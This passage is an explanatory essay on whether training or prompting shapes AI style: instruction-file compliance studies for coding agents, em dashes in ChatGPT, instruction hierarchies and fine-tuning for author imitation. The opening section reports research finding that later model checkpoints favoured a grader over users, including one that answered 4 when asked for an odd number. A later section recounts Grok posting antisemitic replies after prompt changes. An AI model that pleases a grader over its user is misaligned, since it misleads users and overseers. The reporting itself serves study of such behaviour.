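If double quotes appear in 70% of programs when the grader wants them and 30% when the other party does, the gap is about 1.7 (an odds ratio of 5.4). If they appear in 95% of programs in both cases, the gap is zero. A fixed habit cancels out, however strong, so the gap reflects only the effect of the model's beliefs about what each party wants.

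Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to authority in general doesn't explain the increase. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises, which are closer to what people do with a coding agent. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or remembered more of them by reasoning for longer, and found that neither accounted for the increase.

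The researchers also tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It identified the right party for all three on the short Python problems. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute the failure to how that model was trained, and they may be right, but this kind of error would make a model look like a reward-seeker.

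The main limitation in applying this study to ordinary style instructions is that its users were a distant community described in documents. A person who types "use loops" into a prompt is a different kind of authority, and the models had been trained extensively to follow such requests. The checkpoints were also unfinished models that OpenAI never released in that form. One example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, involves a direct request. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

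The study therefore doesn't explain why an assistant keeps praising its user after being told to stop. A habit like the goblin metaphors is enough to explain that, and the study's measure is designed to cancel out habits. Reward-seeking could even make an assistant follow style instructions more closely, if graders checked for compliance during its training. But it might then follow them best where it expected a check, which would again mean following word limits more closely than requests for a plainer tone.

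## Instruction files in code repositories: how often agents follow them

OpenAI writes the developer prompt, so it could put its goblin ban there. Developers who use a coding agent usually put their own rules in an instruction file, and several studies have measured how often agents follow them. These studies tested rules about code, where a program can check compliance, so the results apply only indirectly to tone.

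### How the file reaches the model

Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above that one. It also loads a personal file for all of the user's projects and any file the user's organisation has installed. According to Anthropic, none of these files replaces another. Claude Code joins them from the broadest to the most specific, so a project's instructions come after the user's general ones. It loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only when the agent starts working on files there.

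AGENTS.md is an open format that agents from several companies read. It is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the format, suggests that large repositories put a separate file in each package, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 at one count. Claude Code used to ignore AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imported it. Current versions read it by default, but only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.md to a project can therefore unknowingly stop Claude Code from reading the existing AGENTS.md.

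According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts with the user's personal file, then works down from the top of the project to the current folder, taking at most one file from each folder. It stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default, or roughly five thousand words. The most specific files come last, so a very long general file can leave no room for the instructions that were supposed to take priority.

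OpenAI states that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the combined prompt. But this order doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the later instruction. That depends on how the model handles contradictions, which companies influence by training models to rank instructions by source. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, gave project rules "higher priority" than personal rules because project rules load later. The current version says that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either one.

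Neither company promises that its agent will follow an instruction file. Anthropic warns that compliance is least certain when instructions are vague or contradict each other, and recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Requests about tone, such as "Be direct", are often vaguer. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarise its instructions, which is a good way to check whether the file loaded but doesn't test whether the agent will follow it.

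An instruction can also disappear during a session. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code can replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the model's input. Instruction files in subfolders return when the agent next works in those folders. A correction typed only into the chat may be lost if the summary leaves it out. If an agent stops following a rule late in a session, the rule may no longer be in its input, so that is the first thing to check.

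### What developers put in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The most common subjects were testing (75.9% of files), implementation details (70.8%) and the structure of the software (68.1%). Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code files and 335.5 for Codex files. Developers kept adding to their files in small steps and rarely deleted anything.

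*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarizes a census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), that found instruction files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. About three-quarters of the directives in the census came without a reason. Ghimire and Damian also mention a survey in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition. If that is typical, many rules are in the file because the agent had already done the opposite. Agents could well follow such rules less often than rules in general, since developers have little reason to write down what an agent does anyway.

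### One rule in 1,650 sessions

Damon McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested a single rule that was easy to check. A line in CLAUDE.md required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. A program then checked whether each function in the finished code began with it. The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

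The comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions without the file, and in 60% to 68% of functions with it, depending on the file's size. One line of text therefore had a very large effect, but the agent still left out the comment about a third of the time. The rule's difficulty probably doesn't explain the omissions, since following it takes a few characters and no judgement.

McMillan also varied four features of the files that developers often worry about.

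| Feature | Versions tested | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, and with two further CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
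| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features made a statistically detectable difference. A further analysis favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of about 10 for size and about 19 for contradiction. The size analysis tested for a steady trend, so it is weaker evidence against a rise and fall like the one in the table. For position and number of files, the experiment could not rule out differences of up to about six percentage points.

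The size result doesn't support Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, at least for files of up to 500 lines, because the shortest file had the lowest compliance. But McMillan lengthened the files with ordinary project information and measured the same single rule each time. Compliance may differ when a file grows because its owner keeps adding rules, as *SEQUOR* found when instructions accumulated over a conversation.

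The contradiction result is more surprising, because the second file banned all comments inside functions except documentation. If Claude picked arbitrarily between conflicting rules, as Anthropic says it may, compliance should have dropped. It may not have dropped because of the order of the files. Claude Code did not yet read AGENTS.md automatically, so McMillan imported it with a line at the top of CLAUDE.md. The ban therefore came before the "@tracked" rule in the model's input, and Claude followed the later, more specific rule about as often as it did without the contradiction. McMillan didn't test the reverse order, so a contradiction placed after the rule might still reduce compliance.

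### Differences between tasks and models

The programming task made much more difference than the layout of the files.

| Task | Functions per session | Share with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a page that reports whether the server is working | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

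The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Compliance was about 63% across all the functions in this table, but it would be 71% if each task counted equally, because the sidebar task had the lowest rate and produced the most functions. A figure such as "agents follow instruction files two-thirds of the time" means little without a description of the tasks.

The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. None of the functions already in the project began with the comment, so the agent had a rule requiring it and many examples without it. A model trained to continue text may well follow the examples. McMillan lists existing patterns as one possible influence but warns that this task differed from the others in several ways, and one task isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

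Real projects often contain this kind of conflict between rules and code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules from instruction files about which parts of a program may depend on which others. Existing code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. An agent that copies the surrounding code in such a project will break the rule, so the violation doesn't have to come from a preference learned in training. They also found 14 new violations in 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes), too few to tell whether agents break these rules more often than people do.

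Compliance also varied with the model and the project. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 included the comment in 54.9% of functions, while Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, included it in 67.7%. On a larger codebase, Sonnet's rate was 56.7%.

Claude Opus 4.7 did better, at 82.0%, but McMillan had to run it with a newer version of Claude Code, in which reasoning before answering was on by default. The improvement could have come from the model, the software or the extra reasoning. In 18 of its 100 sessions with an instruction file, Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing code. Nobody was there to answer, so these sessions produced no functions and don't count towards the 82.0%. If it would have done badly in those sessions, the figure is too high.

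### How compliance falls within a session

The agent was less likely to include the comment as it wrote more functions. McMillan reports this as an odds ratio of 0.944 for each additional function. The odds of compliance are the probability that the comment is present divided by the probability that it is missing. Suppose compliance starts at 80%, which gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After ten more functions at the average rate of decline, the odds are

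4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25,

and the probability is 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. The decline is slow for any one function, but it adds up over a long session.

The size of that average decline varied widely between tasks. The login system showed no detectable overall decline, with an odds ratio of 1.005, compared with 0.955 for the sidebar and 0.831 for the dashboard. Starting from the same 80%, ten more functions would leave compliance at about 81% for the login system, 72% for the sidebar and 39% for the dashboard. The decline wasn't steady within tasks either. In the login task, compliance fell early and later recovered.

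Compliance also depended on the type of file. In the dashboard task, when functions were in component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, the agent included the comment in 98% of the first three functions, 66% of functions 4 to 15 and 14% of functions 16 to 23. In files that define whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. If the model had simply lost track of the rule, it should have left out the comment in both types of file.

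McMillan had not planned to test for the decline but noticed it while analysing the data, and patterns found this way are sometimes due to chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this one, because the effect is very large relative to its statistical uncertainty and had the same direction in Opus 4.6 and on the second codebase. A planned replication would still be worthwhile, particularly because the agent tended to write different kinds of functions early and late in a session.

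The cause is unknown. As with the decline in *SEQUOR*, it presumably lies in the input rather than the weights, and most of what the agent adds to the input is code. Each function the agent writes without the comment becomes another example without it, which could make further omissions more likely. Still, in sessions with at least one omission, the agent included the comment in 55% of the functions after the first omission, which typically came at the fourth function.

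The agent sometimes omitted the comment even in sessions where it mentioned the rule. It mentioned the rule in 112 of 1,150 sessions, and in those sessions it included the comment in 72.0% of functions, compared with 62.8% in the others. Mentioning the rule may have helped, or the agent may have mentioned it in sessions where it was already more likely to follow it.

A developer would probably have a worse impression of the agent than these percentages suggest. In 756 of the 1,150 sessions, at least one function lacked the comment. Based on the rates for the two small tasks, at least 378 of the other 394 sessions were short ones from those tasks, so at most 16 of the 690 longer sessions had the comment in every function. The developer could therefore have found a violation in about 98% of the longer sessions, even though the agent followed the rule in most functions.

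These sessions also differ from ordinary use because in each one the agent carried out a single request without further messages. In a real session, the user might repeat the rule, correct an omission or change the subject, and compaction might put the instruction file back into the input. *SEQUOR* measured a decline over conversational turns, whereas this decline was over functions within a single turn. The two may have a common cause, but a rate of decline per function can't be converted into a rate per turn.

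### A study in which agents followed their files well

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents generally follow the instructions in these files, though they mainly studied whether the files help agents finish programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less popular ones whose developers had written instruction files. Four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted the tasks with no file and with a file the agent had generated. The agents also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files.

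Generated files lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased the cost of running the agents by an average of 20% and 23% in the two sets of tasks, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

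Records of the agents' actions show that they acted on the files, so ignored instructions don't explain those results. With a file present, agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and used its own tools more often. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. For tools specific to a project, the averages were 2.5 times per task when mentioned and fewer than 0.05 when not. The extra work explains much of the cost, and generated files also led GPT-5.2 to use 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens.

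GPT-5.1 mini did some pointless work, running several commands to find the instruction file and reading it repeatedly, although its contents were already in the model's input. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that descriptions of a project's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. They recommend using instruction files for requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project's other documentation. Not every study has found higher costs. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, cite one by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files were associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens.

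The two studies seem to disagree about compliance mainly because they counted different things. McMillan counted every function in which the agent should have added the comment. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how often agents used a tool, but not how often they should have used it. An average of 1.6 uses of uv per task could come from agents that always complied, or from agents that used uv once or twice and then went back to another package manager.

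McMillan's results would look just as good if reported the same way. In the login task, the agent wrote 16 functions per session and included the comment in 72.7% of them, or about 12, compared with none when there was no file. This comparison shows that the instruction file affected the agent, but the agent still left the comment out of about four functions per session. Those omissions matter to anyone who needs the comment in every function, and an automatic check would serve them better than another reminder.

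It may also matter whether breaking an instruction causes an error. If a project depends on uv, using another tool can cause an error, which the agent sees and can correct. A missing "@tracked" comment causes no error. After accounting for the task, McMillan found no detectable relationship between including the comment and passing the project's tests. Most violations of tone cause no error either, since praising the user doesn't break the code.

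### Rules from real files, and rules about tone

Voria and colleagues measured compliance with rules that developers had written for their own projects. They linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. They took explicit instructions from the files that call for a specific action and leave visible evidence in the code. A language model then wrote a script to check each instruction. The researchers kept a script only if it passed enough test cases and agreed with at least one independently written script.

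Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The results varied by kind of instruction and by agent. This pattern matches many developers' experience better than a uniform failure rate of one in three would. An average across instructions is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, since an agent that runs the tests every time may still ignore a request for brevity.

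All of these commits came from projects with instruction files, so the compliance rate may include what the agents would have done anyway. McMillan's experiment doesn't have this problem, because the trained default rate for "@tracked" was zero. When agents never follow an instruction, the cause might be a strong habit, but it might also be unclear wording, existing code that contradicts the rule, or a faulty script.

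Neither McMillan nor Gloaguen and colleagues measured tone or tested a rule against a habit known to come from training. Models don't write "@tracked" unprompted, but there is no sign that post-training taught them to avoid it. The omissions show that a model can fail to follow a simple instruction in its input, but not that RLHF overrode the instruction. A model without preference training might have left out the comment just as often. The tool-use results, which suggest that one mention is usually enough to change what an agent does, don't test a trained habit either.

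Voria and colleagues studied a much wider range of instructions, but their method also leaves out the tone of an agent's replies. They could check only what appears in a commit, which contains the changed files and a short description but not the conversation that led to them. If an agent praises the user's idea and then makes the right change, the praise doesn't appear in the commit.

Even a test of tone rules would need to separate training from other causes. Claude Code has its own system prompt, and when a user's rules seem to have no effect, Anthropic advises checking whether those rules compete with guidance the software adds. The company once used that prompt to limit the length of Claude's replies, so a request for more detail at the time would have conflicted with that instruction as well as with any trained habit. The length and content of the session also matter, as the decline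 within McMillan's sessions shows.

To isolate the effect of training, one could compare two bans that are equally easy to check. The first could prohibit a word that post-training made more common, such as "crucial". The second could prohibit a word that the assistant uses just as often by default, but that its base model already used at the same rate. The agent would do the same tasks under each ban, with the ban in the same position in the same file. If it broke the first ban more often, a plausible reason would be that the habit came from post-training. If it broke both equally often, the violations would look more like the ordinary unreliability that McMillan found with a comment no model had learned to write or avoid.

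## Instructions that did change the style

A single sentence in a prompt can sometimes remove a habit completely. For *The Last Fingerprint*, E. M. Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first with no formatting instructions and then with a request for flowing prose and no headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. Ten of the models used some of this formatting by default, and nine of those ten used none when given the request. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 6.27 formatting features per 1,000 words to none. The exception, Claude Haiku 3.5, went from 5.36 to 0.9.

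Reward models and human voters both tend to favour lists and bold type, so preference training probably strengthens the habit of using them. A one-sentence instruction still overrode it. The essays were single replies, so the experiment can't show whether the formatting would have returned later in a long conversation.

### Em dashes in ChatGPT

Em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, were harder to get rid of. ChatGPT kept using them even when users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". The company's own post claimed only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding them if users asked for this in their custom instructions, according to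 heise's *Sam Altman*.

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), doesn't mention em dashes, but it lists two changes that could have helped. The new models followed custom instructions more closely, and edits to a user's settings now took effect in conversations already under way, not only in new ones. Previously, someone who banned em dashes in the settings halfway through a chat would have kept seeing them in that chat, because the ban never reached the model. The old settings behavior can explain only some of the complaints, and OpenAI doesn't say how it made the models more compliant.

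OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a user who asks for replies of exactly six words. GPT-5 did this in two of three replies but added a paragraph of travel suggestions in the other. GPT-5.1 kept to six words every time, although one reply was the barely grammatical "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals." OpenAI picked the example, so it shows what kind of failure the company wanted to fix but not how common it was.

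Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI had not reduced ChatGPT's default use of em dashes in November, and that some users replied to Altman with examples of em dashes that appeared despite the instruction. A user quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* saw fewer em dashes but many more colons. If that was common, the instruction had removed em dashes without changing the kind of sentence that needs such a mark. The writer Gwern asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problem or only patched its most useful indicator.

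The same release made ChatGPT's default tone warmer, and some users complained of more flattery. One had to add custom instructions because even the Efficient preset opened with "good question". thezvi had no obvious problem with flattery and presumed that custom instructions against it were the reason. So a single update could move the default away from what these users wanted and also make the model more responsive to their instructions. That fits Dierking and colleagues' finding that a model's default and its response to instructions can change separately.

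### What the measurements show

Neither Altman nor OpenAI published a compliance rate with the announcement. The closest measurement comes from another experiment in *The Last Fingerprint* (early 2026). Four models wrote essays under three sets of instructions. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words, and the last column gives the share of the default rate that remained under the ban.

| Model | No guidance | No headings, lists or bold | The same, plus "Do not use em dashes" | Share remaining |
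|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

With the full set of instructions, GPT-4.1 used two-thirds fewer em dashes, but nearly four remained in a 1,000-word essay. That is above the average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays, and a user would probably say the model had ignored the ban. In essays of about 5,000 words, the ban only halved GPT-4.1's rate, to 6.97 per 1,000 words.

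Claude Opus 4.6 shows most clearly that an instruction can overcome a strong habit. It used em dashes often by default but never when the instructions banned them. It also used almost none when the instructions ruled out only headings, lists and bold type, so it applied the request for plain prose more broadly than the wording required.

The zero for GPT-5.4 is less informative because the model used few em dashes to begin with. If the instructions had reduced its em dashes only by the same proportion as GPT-4.1's, about 0.25 per 1,000 words would have remained. A 10,000-word sample, the size used in the paper's main experiment, would then contain two or three em dashes on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none by chance. GPT-5.4 may follow the ban better than GPT-4.1, or it may only have a weaker tendency to use em dashes.

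These tests can't confirm Altman's claim. Freeburg did not test GPT-5.1, and put the ban in the essay request sent directly to the models rather than in ChatGPT's custom instructions. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), so nobody can repeat the comparison there now. There seems to be no published before-and-after measurement of the update.

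The default appears to have changed in later models. GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words in the twelve-model experiment, compared with 10.62 for GPT-4.1. Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* reports a small, informal test with five prompts designed to bring out dashes. In that test, GPT-5's rate was about three-quarters of GPT-4.1's, and GPT-5.5's was about two-fifths. The decline wasn't steady, since the older GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-4.1 in both tests. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to May 2026 list many changes to tone but none to em dashes, so it isn't clear whether the company reduced them on purpose.

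### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, replies publicly to posts that mention it. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI disabled it the same day and published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. The company said that a code change on the night of 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input, where they remained for 16 hours.

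xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes, and identified three instructions that mattered. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

Two of the three lines concern style, so the case is relevant to ordinary requests about tone. According to xAI, the instruction to match a post's tone led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. An instruction about tone therefore also changed the claims Grok made. Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code also affected more than style, though far less seriously, by contributing to worse code.

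There is fairly good evidence that the instructions were at least a trigger for the behaviour. It began within hours of the code change, and xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause and that other services using its models were unaffected. However, xAI had an interest in blaming a stray piece of code, and its statement includes no rates or transcripts from the ablations. The recovery doesn't show that the instructions were the sole cause either, because xAI deleted them, rebuilt the surrounding system and added measures to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

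Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users were already complaining of a shift to the right after the weekend's changes. According to an analysis on CBS News, the weekend's instructions were likely key factors in the incident, but they are not among the three lines that xAI later blamed.

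Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was discussing the line from the weekend, before xAI published its full explanation. In that explanation, xAI named other lines and reported ablations, which answers part of his objection. But xAI didn't explain why the model wrote such things at all, when post-training should have made it refuse whatever the prompt's tone.

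Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", according to a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. Grok had made some of the offensive remarks without prompting from users, so manipulation can't explain all of them. The instruction to be blunt might explain them, since it applied whatever a user wrote.

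Training may also have contributed. In June 2025 Musk had asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements with which to train Grok, and PolitiFact found that many of the replies were false. It is unclear whether xAI used them. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive gave a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 part of the published instructions, along with sample dialogues based on some of those replies. The model produced answers like Grok's to three of the questions that had caused the scandal. But the dialogues were a stand-in for possible training data, and the model received them together with the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A commenter had concluded that the system prompt alone did not reproduce the behaviour.

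The instructions probably triggered behaviour that Grok's training had not ruled out. A model with different training might have treated the same lines as a request for informal language. Even so, a few lines of text changed a widely used chatbot overnight, which we would not expect if training always overrode prompts.

xAI also treated the prompt as the place to make repairs. A week later, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. The company edited the prompt again, adding a line that required independent analysis, as Willison (2025) documents. OpenAI has used the same method for a routine change of tone. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational with what its release notes call a system prompt update. The manner that a user experiences as an assistant's default can therefore come partly from a prompt the user didn't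 write.

### How models learn to rank instructions

When a company's prompt and a user's message specify conflicting styles, the model can't follow both. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source, mainly as a defence against attacks. Their training examples combine instructions from several sources. The model learns to follow all of them if they are compatible, and otherwise to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

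OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, now ranks instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override root rules. Guidelines are defaults, which include an assistant's usual style. By OpenAI's standard, then, a user's ban on em dashes outranks the assistant's habit of using them, and any that remain are errors. But a developer's instruction to use bullet points outranks a user's request for plain paragraphs, unless the developer lets the user choose.

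Models have not always followed such rankings. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models conflicting instructions, including simple ones about formatting, and varied which had priority. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the models did not reliably follow the one in the system prompt. They also tended strongly to follow certain kinds of constraint, regardless of which instruction had priority.

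Such a preference can look like obedience. Suppose a system prompt asks for lower case, the user asks for capitals, and the model writes in lower case 80% of the time. It appears to follow the system prompt. A researcher then swaps the two instructions, and the model still writes in lower case 70% of the time, so it now follows the system prompt in only 30% of cases. Moving the request for lower case from the user's message to the system prompt raised its success by just ten percentage points, so most of the apparent obedience in the first arrangement came from a preference for lower case.

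A style instruction seems more effective than it is when it asks for what the model already tends to do. A developer who asks for bullet points in a system prompt may conclude that system prompts are powerful, while another who asks for no bullet points may conclude the opposite. A fair comparison would test both requests in both the system prompt and the user message, and also record what the model does with neither request.

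Geng and colleagues found that rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models brought only modest improvements. In a short review of this research, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reports evidence that models respond more to framings such as authority and expertise than to formal markers of priority. McMillan's own test of contradicting rules doesn't show how models rank instructions from different sources, because both rules reached Claude through the same file.

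The models in *Control Illusion* date from early 2025 or before, so the results are poor evidence of how well current models prioritize conflicting instructions. GPT-5.1's better compliance with custom instructions isn't conclusive evidence either, because a model can get better at following a user's instruction when nothing contradicts it and still be inconsistent when a developer has asked for something else.

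### Whether the claim can be tested

Someone who believes that training beats prompting can easily explain all these cases. If an instruction fails, the trained habit was too strong, and if it works, the model learned to follow instructions in training. The second explanation is largely right. Olmo 3's chat model followed precise instructions better after each stage of post-training, and in the calculation for overused words, an instruction's effect depended heavily on whether the reward accounted for it. OpenAI also relied on trained obedience when it banned mentions of goblins in the Codex prompt. In his complaint about Grok, Musk also assumed that xAI can adjust how readily a model complies.

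But models can also respond to prompts without post-training. The base models in Lin and colleagues' experiment wrote like assistants after three sample exchanges, and guive's base model took on a persona in a similar way. This happens because a base model continues the kind of text it is given. Post-training probably matters more for a bare command such as "Do not use em dashes", which names a style without showing it.

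The larger problem is that a claim can't be proved wrong if both success and failure count in its favour. *The Last Fingerprint* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own theory, which traces em dashes to formatted text in the training data. Under this theory, fine-tuning amplified the tendency in models that use many em dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. Freeburg suggests a stronger test with models trained on very little formatted text, which should use few em dashes even before fine-tuning if the theory is right.

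The slogan also treats training and instructions as rivals, when users often need both. If Altman's account is right, GPT-5.1 still used em dashes by default, and earlier models used them even when told not to. Getting rid of them took both an instruction and a model that had become better at following it.

A more useful version of the claim is that, for a given model and habit, no instruction will bring the habit below a stated rate, but further training will. For em dashes in Claude Opus 4.6, the first part is false, at least in short essays. For GPT-4.1, the first part has not been refuted, but only one wording of the ban has been tested. Giving the model examples, repeating the instruction or asking for a revision could still refute it. Testing the second part would require training the same model further and then having it write the same essays.

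The strength of a habit is not enough to predict whether an instruction will work. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 used em dashes at nearly equal rates by default, 8.46 and 8.66 per 1,000 words, but when told not to use them, one used none and the other used 1.57. These figures give little support to the idea that stronger defaults are harder to reduce, though two models are too few to settle the question.

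To find out whether an update improved compliance or only changed the default, a researcher needs to measure the habit in both the old and new models, with and without the instruction, and compare the share that remains when the instruction is present. Suppose the old model uses ten em dashes per 1,000 words by default and four under a ban, so that 40% remain. If the new model uses five and two, its default has halved, but 40% still remain under the ban. If it uses ten and one, the default hasn't changed, but only 10% remain under the ban. If a better-worded ban also brought the old model down to one, the new training wasn't necessary for that improvement.

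The same approach would help explain Grok's behavior. xAI's ablations varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, but nobody seems to have published the reverse experiment, which would give the July instructions and the same threads to several models with different post-training. The more of those models that behaved as Grok did, the more likely it would be that the instructions, rather than Grok's training, were the main cause.

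## Prompting compared with fine-tuning for voice and persona

Researchers have also tested whether training beats prompting by using both methods to aim for the same style. The targets were the prose of particular authors and personas such as a sarcastic or loving assistant. Training did better on most measures for both kinds of target, but other things differed besides the method.

### Imitating fifty authors

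In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three writers and all three models imitated each author. Writers and models received the same prompt, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain.

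For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought the author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained the copy to produce each excerpt from its description, and so to turn a plain summary into that author's prose. The training data did not include the passage that the copy would be tested on.

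Readers compared one human passage with one AI passage without knowing which was which. Some chose the better written passage. Others also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. They divide the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage, then

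odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]².

The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so 8.16 means readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. Reading 8.16 as ordinary odds would give 89%. The table shows each odds ratio with the share of choices for the AI passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
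| Expert | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and writing quality. General readers already saw no difference in style between the prompted AI passages and the human ones, and they thought the AI passages were better written.

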